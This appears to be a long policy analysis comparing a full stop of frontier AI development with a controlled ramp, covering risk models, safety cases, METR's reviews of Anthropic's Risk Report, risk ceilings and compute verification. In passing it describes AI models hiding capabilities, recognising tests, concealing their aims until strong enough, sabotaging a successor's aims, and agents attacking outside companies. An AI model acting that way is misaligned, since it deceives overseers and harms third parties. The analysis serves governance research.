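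A regulator then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months. If the company uses this allowance to raise safety's share of computing power to a constant 15% or so, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. If it does most of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of the computing power and returning to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51%. Early safety work reduces all the later risk, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

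Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI reaches each new level, but people also spend longer exposed to the risks of each level, and customers wait longer for better models. The cuts become more valuable if the regulator allows customers to lose more:

| Customer services given up | Risk if only customers give up chips | Risk if research gives up chips too, and customers can use its chips afterward | Risk if research gives up chips too, and customers can't use its chips afterward |
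|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

"Afterward" means after the company has built top-expert-level AI and no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can then use those chips, they lose more from any delay in reaching that point, so cutting research is less attractive.

Gan presents these figures as the consequences of a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. They depend on several strong assumptions:

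- A 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project, but the project's 40% was for a regime based on safety cases, and treating it as a pause is Gan's choice.
- Half of what the company learns about safety at its usual pace needs no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so it doubles when the share quadruples.
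- Safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the danger ends when the company reaches top-expert-level AI.
- Computing power doubles every six months.
- The regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the rules.

The first assumption makes safety research so productive that, even at the original 5% share, about eight months of it halve all later risk. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, cutting capability research would be a worse way to reduce risk than taking the same chips from customers.

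The split of computing power between capability research and customers also matters. If capability research starts with more than 64%, moving chips to safety sacrifices less when they come from capability research than when they come from customers, even if customers could use all of capability research's chips afterward. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64%. Even so, a regulator might do better to cut capability research first at a company like this.

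Gan's model can't settle the choice between a ramp and a stop. It requires the company to reach top-expert-level AI with at most 12 months of delay, which excludes a years-long halt. Its main version also assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, which leaves out the main argument for a ramp.

That second assumption helps explain why Gan recommends doing safety work early while Calero wants to save time for later. Gan calculates that shifting the emphasis to later could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. AI labor that doubled every year would grow only 2.8-fold in that time. But in the model, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end. If it did the same for safety research, saving some of the computing power for later could be better.

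## Which keeps a wider margin of safety?

The safety margin is the gap between the most capable existing AI and the least capable AI that could cause a catastrophe. A full stop holds the most capable AI roughly at its current level, while a controlled ramp moves it toward the dangerous level and relies on tests to show when to halt.

Stronger confinement and better defenses also raise the danger point, because an AI then has to be more capable to do the same harm. A ramp therefore keeps its margin if safety work raises the danger point at least as fast as developers raise capability. During a stop, almost any success in safety work widens the margin, though better ways of using existing models may narrow it slightly.

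### Measuring the distance

On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe once it can complete tasks of a certain length:

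| Assumed danger point | Doublings away | Time left at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| A week of work (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months |
| A month of work (170 hours) | 2.7 | 10 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest, or whether task length is the right measure, since an AI might become dangerous mainly through its skill at hacking or persuasion. The starting point is also uncertain, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much better a new one is.

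Measuring what an AI would try to do is even harder than measuring what it can do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model trustworthy or just good at those tests. She thinks it is hard to limit the risk with confidence even a few months ahead, because automated research might suddenly produce far more capable AI.

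A stop can keep the most capable AI from getting closer to the danger point without precise measurements, but only if existing models are still on the safe side of that point. MIRI's draft lets people keep using the frontier models they already have. A stop that began in late 2026 would preserve whatever margin those models had left, but it couldn't restore margin already lost.

### Approval by safety case

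In a ramp, the developer has to submit a safety case to auditors before each step. If the auditors aren't convinced, the developer must halt until it has dealt with their concerns.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment builds on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe faults affecting all of a model's behavior are very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The claim about unnoticed faults rests partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail: models may be hiding more ability or recognizing tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or aims may change suddenly as they get larger.

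Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

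Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. With more access, they might have found better evidence of safety, but also more problems.

Their reasoning counts against a ramp. If July's models were safe mostly because they were too weak to do great harm, each increase in capability weakens that reason. The argument for safety then depends more on safeguards and alignment, which METR trusted less. Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, as ai.rud.is notes.

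The review also leaves open what an auditor with the power to halt development should have done. A strict auditor would have rejected the safety case and stopped a company whose models were probably safe, while a lenient one would have approved it on a best guess. The same problem had come up earlier in the year, when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. A ramp needs a rule for such cases, which may be the most common.

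### Westover's objections

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects auditors to be lenient in practice. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment without clear principles, while companies pushed hard for approval. Dangerous development would then continue with official approval. Vague standards would also make it easier for regulators to favor one company over another.

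Plan A conflicts with part of this, since it argues that confinement can support a safety case for top-expert-level AI. There is such a case in theory, but it depends on attackers finding the weak points before the AI does, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that companies aren't yet close to the standard the case requires.

Westover's second complaint is that approval may take effect too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, even knowing exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Stopping now is a more believable signal because it costs money. A pause whose date depends on a future test result may also surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate.

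A safety case can also overlook the risk of theft. A company might satisfy its auditors that it won't use a dangerous model, while a foreign government steals the methods for building one. Westover admits that poor security doesn't prove that companies should pause at once. They might protect themselves sooner if they kept developing AI until it could help secure their systems, then paused to do that work. Plan A partly answers this objection by requiring protection against weight theft before training restarts, but it publishes research methods, so it does nothing to stop them from spreading.

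Approval rules can discourage testing. If a bad result stops development, a company has a reason to avoid tests in which its model might misbehave, and to keep the model away from the public. People outside the company would then know less about the most capable AI.

Regulators could fix some of these faults by making security part of every decision, requiring tests chosen by outsiders and setting the ceiling well below the estimated danger point. A bigger buffer leaves more time to slow down, but regulators need some idea of where the danger point is to decide how big to make it. Until they have that, Westover prefers simpler restrictions, such as waiting periods and caps on research compute, followed if possible by an international ban that lasts until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely.

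### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, had taken a more hopeful view in August. *How to pace the US frontier* calls a maximum level of risk for each company its "best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime". The two positions are compatible, because the August proposal says such a regime needs preparation and competent assessors, and Westover is writing about what to do before those are in place.

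Under the proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's operations will cause an existential catastrophe over some future period. The regulator would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and any company whose average exceeded the ceiling would have to reduce its risk. The regulator needs forecasts because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control.

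The advantage of a risk ceiling is that a company can comply by becoming safer as well as by slowing down. Suppose it discovers a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims. A compute cap would slow all the company's work but leave that model running, while a risk ceiling would give the company a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had a remedy. The company could also lower its assessed risk by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, or by preparing for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. And it could move faster when the evidence of safety was good, whereas a fixed cap adds most of its extra time while capabilities are low, when that time is less useful.

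The proposal suggests, as an example, a risk ceiling of roughly 1% a month for each company. It starts from the figures that Gan later borrowed, an 18-month climb with a 75% risk at full speed. It then assumes that regulation could cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each compounds to 42%.

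A 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident could kill everyone. Even so, according to the proposal, companies might find it extremely hard to keep the risk down to 1% during an intelligence explosion.

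They might also find it hard to prove. Assessors would need to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk to enforce this ceiling, and the outside reviews that companies already accept don't put a number on the risk. METR wrote in its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Averaging several assessors' estimates reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of mistakes they all share.

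The August proposal lists other weaknesses of its own. A ceiling on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will matter only years later, and it doesn't properly count the harm from stolen or copied models. Companies would pressure assessors. A government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute cap that applied equally to everyone.

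Cotra thinks talk of auditing safety claims is premature because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to audit. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence about the risk of losing control and to publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. But evidence that would settle an argument about safety may also help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

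### The symmetry argument

Critics of a stop often ask how anyone would know when it was safe to end one. One participant in a 2026 online debate about slowing or pausing AI replied that a ramp has the same problem, because people who can't tell when it is safe to end a stop also can't tell when it is safe to take the ramp's next step. In this view, taking a step only shows people whether they survive it, and if they don't, they find out too late. If it turned out during a pause that safety research needed better AI, governments could still lift the pause and proceed slowly.

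Survival is indeed weak evidence. Suppose people begin with no idea how likely a step is to end in catastrophe, and all steps are equally dangerous. A standard result in probability, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the risk of the next step after n safe ones:

risk of next step = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After ten safe steps, the risk is still one in twelve, or about 8%. Reaching 1% would take 98 safe steps. The later steps of a ramp are probably more dangerous than the earlier ones, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

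But people can learn a lot from a step besides whether they survived it. Evaluators can predict the next model's capabilities and how often it will misbehave, then compare their predictions with the results. Researchers can check whether a safety method that worked on one generation still works on the next. A step can also expose failures short of catastrophe, like the July breakout in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Less capable agents might never have revealed that problem. During a stop, researchers can't make these comparisons between generations.

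How much a small step reveals depends on how the danger appears. If AI becomes more dangerous gradually, small failures will come before large ones, and developers on a careful ramp will have a good chance of noticing them. If an AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to win, its record will look clean until the last step. A sudden jump in ability could also come without warning signs. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the ways its argument could be wrong. The symmetry argument is therefore strong if the danger is sudden or hidden and weak if it is gradual and visible, and nobody knows which is more likely.

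Ending a stop too late means losing years of benefits from better AI, including medicines that might have saved lives, while taking a step too early may mean losing control for good. That is a reason to wait when in doubt, as long as waiting is reasonably safe. But a stop that isn't permanent also ends with a step, and the governments that lift it will have to make the same kind of judgment regulators make in a ramp.

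### Steps separated by holds

An intermediate design alternates between full stops and controlled advances. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2023 as what the world would do if everyone shared his views. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.) A global pause would cover work on more capable general AI, work on better algorithms for it, and production of more of the chips most useful for training it. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new pause would begin before anyone went further. He thought it plausible that this cycle should last for decades.

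Karnofsky already wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models of the time, and that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would make them dangerous. He thought the world was far from ready for even the first dangerous models, partly because information security was too weak. If someone stole a model's weights and they spread widely, later improvements could make that model more dangerous. He wanted scientists to understand AI well enough before each advance to be sure of detecting warning signs quickly.

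A participant in the 2026 debate restated the idea with a different test. Progress would halt until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing AI well, and preferably also that society knew how to handle its effects. The participant was responding to a proposal to spread as much progress as was made in 2025 over five to ten years. A constant slow pace would spare governments from choosing when to stop and restart, but the margin of safety would keep shrinking whether or not anyone understood the new systems.

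Karnofsky's test is about the next step, while the restatement covers the AI that people already have. Researchers can answer the restated question more directly because they can examine existing systems. But understanding one model well doesn't guarantee that a more capable successor will be safe, so a cautious regulator would probably want both tests. Plan A's long hold at top-expert level is similar to one of these pauses, and the intermediate design would add others much earlier.

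If regulators applied either test strictly today, the design would begin as a full stop. Scientists don't have a solid understanding of current models, and METR wasn't convinced that Anthropic could confidently rule out misalignment in its own models. The first hold might last as long as MIRI's ban, but it would have an agreed test for what comes next, which MIRI's treaty text leaves out.

Karnofsky didn't think the world would adopt his preferred pause, and he worried that a badly designed partial one could end in a faster race. He supported a compromise in which companies promised to pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Promises like these have proved easy to change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped its commitment to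 slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A government would probably need to enforce a series of holds.

### Adding up the risk

Even small risks add up over a long climb. If each of n steps has a chance p of ending in catastrophe, given that the earlier ones went well, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula works for a monthly ceiling, with months in place of steps:

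| What the rule allows | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.5% each | 4.9% |
| Ten steps at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Ten steps at 3% each | 26% |
| One company at 1% a month for a year | 11% |
| Three companies at 1% a month for a year | 30% |

The gap between 9.6% and 26% could easily come from the quality of the tests. Suppose one in twenty proposed models would be catastrophic and safe models always pass. If the tests catch 80% of the catastrophic models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being catastrophic. If they catch only 40%, the chance is about 3%. Either way, regulators would see a model that had passed its tests.

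A monthly ceiling also must be lower for a longer ramp. The August example covered 18 months. Over five years, a single company at exactly 1% a month would accumulate a 45% risk. Plan A takes ten years from the restart of training to handoff. To keep the total at 15%, roughly the risk that Kokotajlo sees under the plan, the companies' combined risk could average no more than about 0.14% a month.

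Dividing an increase in AI capability into smaller steps doesn't necessarily make it safer. Twenty steps with a 0.5% risk each carry almost exactly the same total risk as ten with a 1% risk each. If AI becomes uncontrollable at one fixed level, developers who keep increasing capability will reach it whatever the size of their steps. Smaller steps lower the total risk only if regulators learn enough between them to stop in time, or if safety researchers use the extra time to raise the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable.

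The same condition applies to a stop. If developers wait ten years and then take the same ten steps at 1% risk each, the total risk is still 9.6%. If research during the wait halves the risk of every step, the total falls to 4.9%. The wait then lowers overall risk as long as it adds less than about 0.5% of catastrophic risk a year, for example from covert projects. If each step would otherwise carry a 3% risk and research halves it, that limit rises to about 1.5% a year.

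How long it would take to halve the risk is a matter of judgment. Lifland thinks making it very small requires many years of slowdown, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If so, a brief stop followed by rapid progress would hardly reduce the total risk, and neither would a ramp that reached superintelligence within a few years, however small its steps.

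## Which is easier to verify?

Neither the United States nor China would rely on the other's promise to slow down, so each would want evidence it could check itself. Some evidence, such as the size of a data center and the electricity it uses, is visible from outside. Inspectors need access to the machines to learn what the chips are computing. A better algorithm is the hardest to detect, because it may exist only in a few researchers' notes.

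The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that governments could verify now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power, how it is divided between training and inference, and where the training data came from. Computing power is convenient to check because it is measurable and few companies have much of it.

### What inspectors have to establish

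A full stop could mean switching off every AI chip, but Plan S lets people keep running existing models. The choice makes a large difference to the inspectors' work:

| What inspectors have to establish | All AI chips off | Plan S | Controlled ramp | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sales records, power use, site visits |
| That no unapproved training takes place | No, if the chips are off | Yes | Yes | Access to the machines |
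| Which models are running, and for what purpose | No | Yes, once existing models can do AI research | Yes | Access to the machines |
| How much computing power goes into research | No | Only that banned research gets none | Yes | Access to the machines, company records |
| How capable new models are | No | For small and medium-sized models | Yes, at every step | Tests of the models |
| That nobody is secretly finding better algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interviews, whistleblowers, publications |

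A ramp also requires inspectors to link each approval to a particular model. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples of claims a company might have to prove. One is that the model running on a given set of chips, perhaps for the company's own AI research, is the one that passed its evaluations. The other is that a training run follows the agreed code and data. Amodo Design, which is building tools to check such claims, wants governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

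Even a perfect record of approvals might not reveal gradual progress. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company that publishes a method for making its AI smoother to use. A lenient regulator approves the method. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests show no change and the paper is too vague to show what the company did. The company has followed the procedure but may have passed the capability ceiling.

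### Finding the chips

Plan A starts by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and that auditors from both countries would check the shipments.

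The governments would also look for existing chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo says about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. Investigators could trace many of the remaining chips through the manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of all chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", and let the other side's auditors inspect them.

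Power use is good evidence of a large site but not of a small one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. Sixteen H100s, the most that Plan S allows outside monitored sites, need about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

Sales records have gaps too. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), an announcement from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough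 for only a few hundred H100s at 2025 prices. Customer records are also of limited use if investigators can't tell who controls the customer. C4ADS describes a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose complicated ownership may include ties to China.

A treaty would make smuggling harder, since both governments would have promised to help stop it. But a government that wanted a secret reserve of chips would have resources for hiding them that no smuggler has. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China began a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the rules competently. If the world has the equivalent of 280 million H100s by then, China could divert the equivalent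 of 280,000 to 3.9 million, with a median estimate of about 1.5 million. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they remain quite uncertain.

Under Plan S, governments would run much the same search, using intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, short-notice inspections, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which owners volunteer their chips, because each government would assume the other was holding some back. They think large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but might appear once governments understood what AI was worth. The search is easier under either regime if it starts early.

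The ramp makes chip tracking harder later. In Plan A, the world's stock grows to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034. If one in every 40,000 went missing, a covert project would gain another 1.5 million, as many as the median estimate for the whole original diversion. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so finding a constant 98.5% of chips would be far too low a rate. Inspectors would have far fewer chips to track under a stop if the two governments also used their option to cap chip production.

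### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are computing without learning everything confidential at the site. A chip could report on its own activity, but its owner might tamper with it or refuse to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow fewer inspections and more kinds of permitted use.

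Another approach is to record network traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices called network taps on every wire that carries data into or out of a cluster. The taps copy the traffic and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive the codes at once, while the data center's owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a code and demand the data behind it, and the owner can't substitute more innocent data because it wouldn't match the code.

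A separate computer, cut off from outside networks, then repeats the recorded work. Suppose the owner says a group of chips was answering customers' questions with an approved model. Rerunning that model on the same questions should produce the same answers. If the chips were training a new model instead, their output shouldn't match.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check n of them, their chance of missing every false one is

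chance of missing all = (1 − f)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 5,000 gives inspectors a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes the taps cover every cable and the inspectors' computer can reliably tell a false record from a true one.

The technology isn't ready, but most of the parts exist. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on connections inside a data center would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the data center's construction cost. They would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record. Engineers still have to solve security problems and work out how to fit the taps into existing systems. Alexander writes that the full set of tools for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, and says he has recommended grants to organizations working on them. Kokotajlo expects the hardware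 to cost several billion dollars, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centers.

Inspectors could also use slow cables to prevent training, as under Plan S. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each update that the chips exchange is about a terabyte, which would take more than a day to send under a limit of 10 megabytes a second. Text conversations with customers could probably fit within that limit. But developers have already trained a much smaller model by compressing the updates and exchanging them only occasionally. If this method worked for a trillion parameters, every five minutes of computing would require about 45 minutes of sending, so training would be roughly ten times slower. That slowdown would be useful, but a large data center could still train a dangerous model given enough time. The limit would also interfere with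 legal models that handle video.

Tests that detect violations can also reveal secrets. Suppose the inspectors' computer could leak only a thousand bits a second. A trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a few pages describing a better algorithm would take a minute or two. Cryptographic proofs might let an owner show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but in small experiments they took more than a million times as long as the computation itself. There would be fewer secrets to protect under Plan A because companies must publish their methods anyway. Under Plan S, inspectors would have to check training code without letting dangerous ideas in it spread, and the inspectors themselves might spread them.

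### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Governments can begin checking how companies use their chips without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like companies to publish the figures but considers the verification more important.

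Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they could see were doing what the company claimed, and that the company had no others. Otherwise, the company could disguise research as customer traffic or move it to an undeclared data center.

Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips depends on such disclosures, even if the rule never mentions computing power. To enforce a waiting period, for example, auditors have to distinguish internal work from customers' work and check that no internal work uses a restricted model. They also have to make sure that the company doesn't run research tasks through its own public service or a rival's newer model. If they miss a group of chips, the company can ignore the rule on those chips.

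Rules about safeguards have the same problem. A government might require companies to monitor their AI agents, but a company could run agents without monitoring on hidden chips. If the penalty for poor safeguards is a pause in training, auditors also need to confirm that training has stopped everywhere.

A simple delay of large training runs may be easier to verify, but research continues during the delay, as it did during Anthropic's six-week one. The unused discoveries could give China something valuable to steal. Lifland also wants to slow the research, which auditors can verify only if they know how companies use their computing power. He says he has medium confidence in the whole argument.

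Some rules are coarse enough to avoid this. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. Inspectors could check much of this from outside by looking at construction sites and power supplies. But a company could still shift its existing chips from customers to research. If it raised research's share of its computing power from 19% to 64%, it would more than triple the computing power available for research without using more electricity.

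Lifland's claim also applies to Plan S. As long as some chips are running, inspectors have to know what those chips are doing and whether others are hidden. A ramp needs more detailed categories, because it limits how much research is done, and someone has to decide which category each project belongs in. It is easier to tell training from inference than to tell safety research from research that makes models both safer and more capable.

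### The argument from simplicity

In a 2025 online debate, supporters of a stop argued that shutting AI development down would be simpler than a "controlled takeoff", a common name for a ramp. Under either plan, governments would first have to agree to put their chips where other governments could inspect them, which would be difficult. A stop would then mainly require them to keep development shut down. A ramp could fail in more ways, because governments would also have to decide which systems to build and judge when each one was safe.

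One opponent accepted that a shutdown was simpler but thought governments would run secret projects despite a ban. The reply was that governments willing to cheat on a ban could cheat on a ramp too. The opponent also doubted that a ramp required countries to move their chips to special sites, since monitoring them in place might be enough. That would change little for inspectors, who would still have to know where every large group of chips was.

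The argument that a full stop is easier to verify is strongest if a stop means all AI chips are off. Inspectors could seal the machines and watch the electricity meters. Any significant use of power would be suspicious, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a program was training a model or serving customers.

Under Plan S, most of those machines would be on. From outside, a data center serving an existing model looks much like one secretly training its successor. A large data center could also exceed the draft's training limits within minutes or hours, so monthly visits would be useless. Inspectors would need continuous records or physical restrictions at every large site, as they would in a ramp.

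They would also have to check what people did with the existing models. This was already a weak point of the proposal in 2025, when MIRI's Aaron Scher acknowledged in a talk on the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it was hard to verify compliance, especially to distinguish benign from dangerous AI activities. The distinction matters more now that existing models can do a good part of AI research. An agent that writes software for a bank and one that writes code for an illegal experiment may use the same model on the same chips. To tell them apart, someone would probably have to examine the content of their work.

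MIRI has also published designs for more detailed monitoring. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system of network taps and random checks that could distinguish training from inference and confirm that a data center runs only approved models, and only for permitted purposes. A ramp would need all of this. A stop that began in late 2026 would probably need most of it too, unless governments were willing to turn off the best existing models.

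A stop still has advantages for inspectors. They don't have to evaluate a new frontier model at every step, and any frontier-scale training run is a violation, whereas in a ramp they have to find out whether the run was approved. A stop can also begin before the monitoring technology is ready, because owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. Regulators could apply the same rule in a ramp, but they couldn't allow much development until the tools worked, so Plan A's opening pause might last longer than a year.

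### How far a covert project could get

Some chips will probably escape inspection, however good the inspections are. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to build AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage. In one branch of its scenario, a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam would be expected to reach top-expert-level AI around 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. A reader found this baffling, because the companies in the scenario would have reached superintelligence within about a year if the race had continued.

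The explanation is mostly the lack of chips, since such a project would have only about a thirtieth of the leading companies' old computing power. The formula for the slowdown from a tenfold cut in research compute gives a rough check, with c, the factor by which the project has fewer chips, in place of the ten:

N = (r × c^β)^(1/(1+β))

With c at 30, Parrack's relation between chips and research speed gives an r, the reduction in research effort, of about 5.7. One year of work then takes about 13 years if β, the measure of how quickly discoveries get harder, is 1, and about eight years if β is 0.3. The project's estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on β, which nobody knows well.

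It also depends on how much help the covert project gets. The formula assumes that its researchers make their own discoveries, but under Plan A they could also use discoveries published by legal companies. A comment from Plan A's side in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a risk of around 10% that a covert project reaches top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

Under Plan S, a covert project would have less to read but more to gain from success. While legal AI stays at its old level, even a modest improvement could give a country the best AI in the world. In Plan A, legal AI keeps improving, and by 2034 a project with 1.5 million hidden H100s would have one for every 40,000 elsewhere. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side similarly argued that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage during a ramp, but might matter greatly under an even stricter stop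 in which governments destroyed most chips and the factories that make them.

### Limits measured in operations

Computing power is easier to verify than capability, but limits set only in training operations can miss very capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

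Suppose governments had set a ceiling of 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, hoping to keep AI roughly as it was. Anthropic could still have trained most of that year's models, and some would have been better than any before them. Outsiders wouldn't have known how close the company was to the limit, because public estimates of its training compute were typically too high. Inspectors would have needed the company's own records, or monitoring devices on its machines, to find out how much compute it had used.

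Regulators running a ramp therefore can't define their capability ceiling by training compute alone. They have to test the models, and a developer or the model itself may have reasons to make it look weaker than it is. Regulators could still use a compute limit to decide which training runs to examine first, as long as they also looked at smaller runs that used better methods.

Plan S sets its main limit at 10^24, a hundred times lower, so it would have blocked any 2026 model trained with close to 10^26. But better software would gradually close that gap. It would do the same for a covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' old computing power. The time this takes depends on how quickly software improves:

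| Yearly reduction in the computing power needed | Time until 10^24 operations achieve what 10^26 did | Time until a thirtieth of the chips can do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1.5 years |

The threefold rate is the historical estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, and the others illustrate faster progress. Even at the slowest rate, a covert project with access to the improvements would make up for its shortage of chips within a few years. The estimate of more than a decade is believable only if governments greatly slow the search for better algorithms. According to Alexander, ordinary university hardware could at some point be enough to train a dangerous AI. No agreement that relies on finding chips could then be verified.

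Counting operations can also miss much of the work of training a model. Developers often train a model by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks, then adjusting it based on the results. The attempts look like ordinary inference and can use far more computing power than the adjustments. A country could run the attempts in a monitored data center and make the adjustments on a few hidden chips. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing this if they also limited traffic into the data center, because the updated model has to be sent back there before it can make the next attempts.

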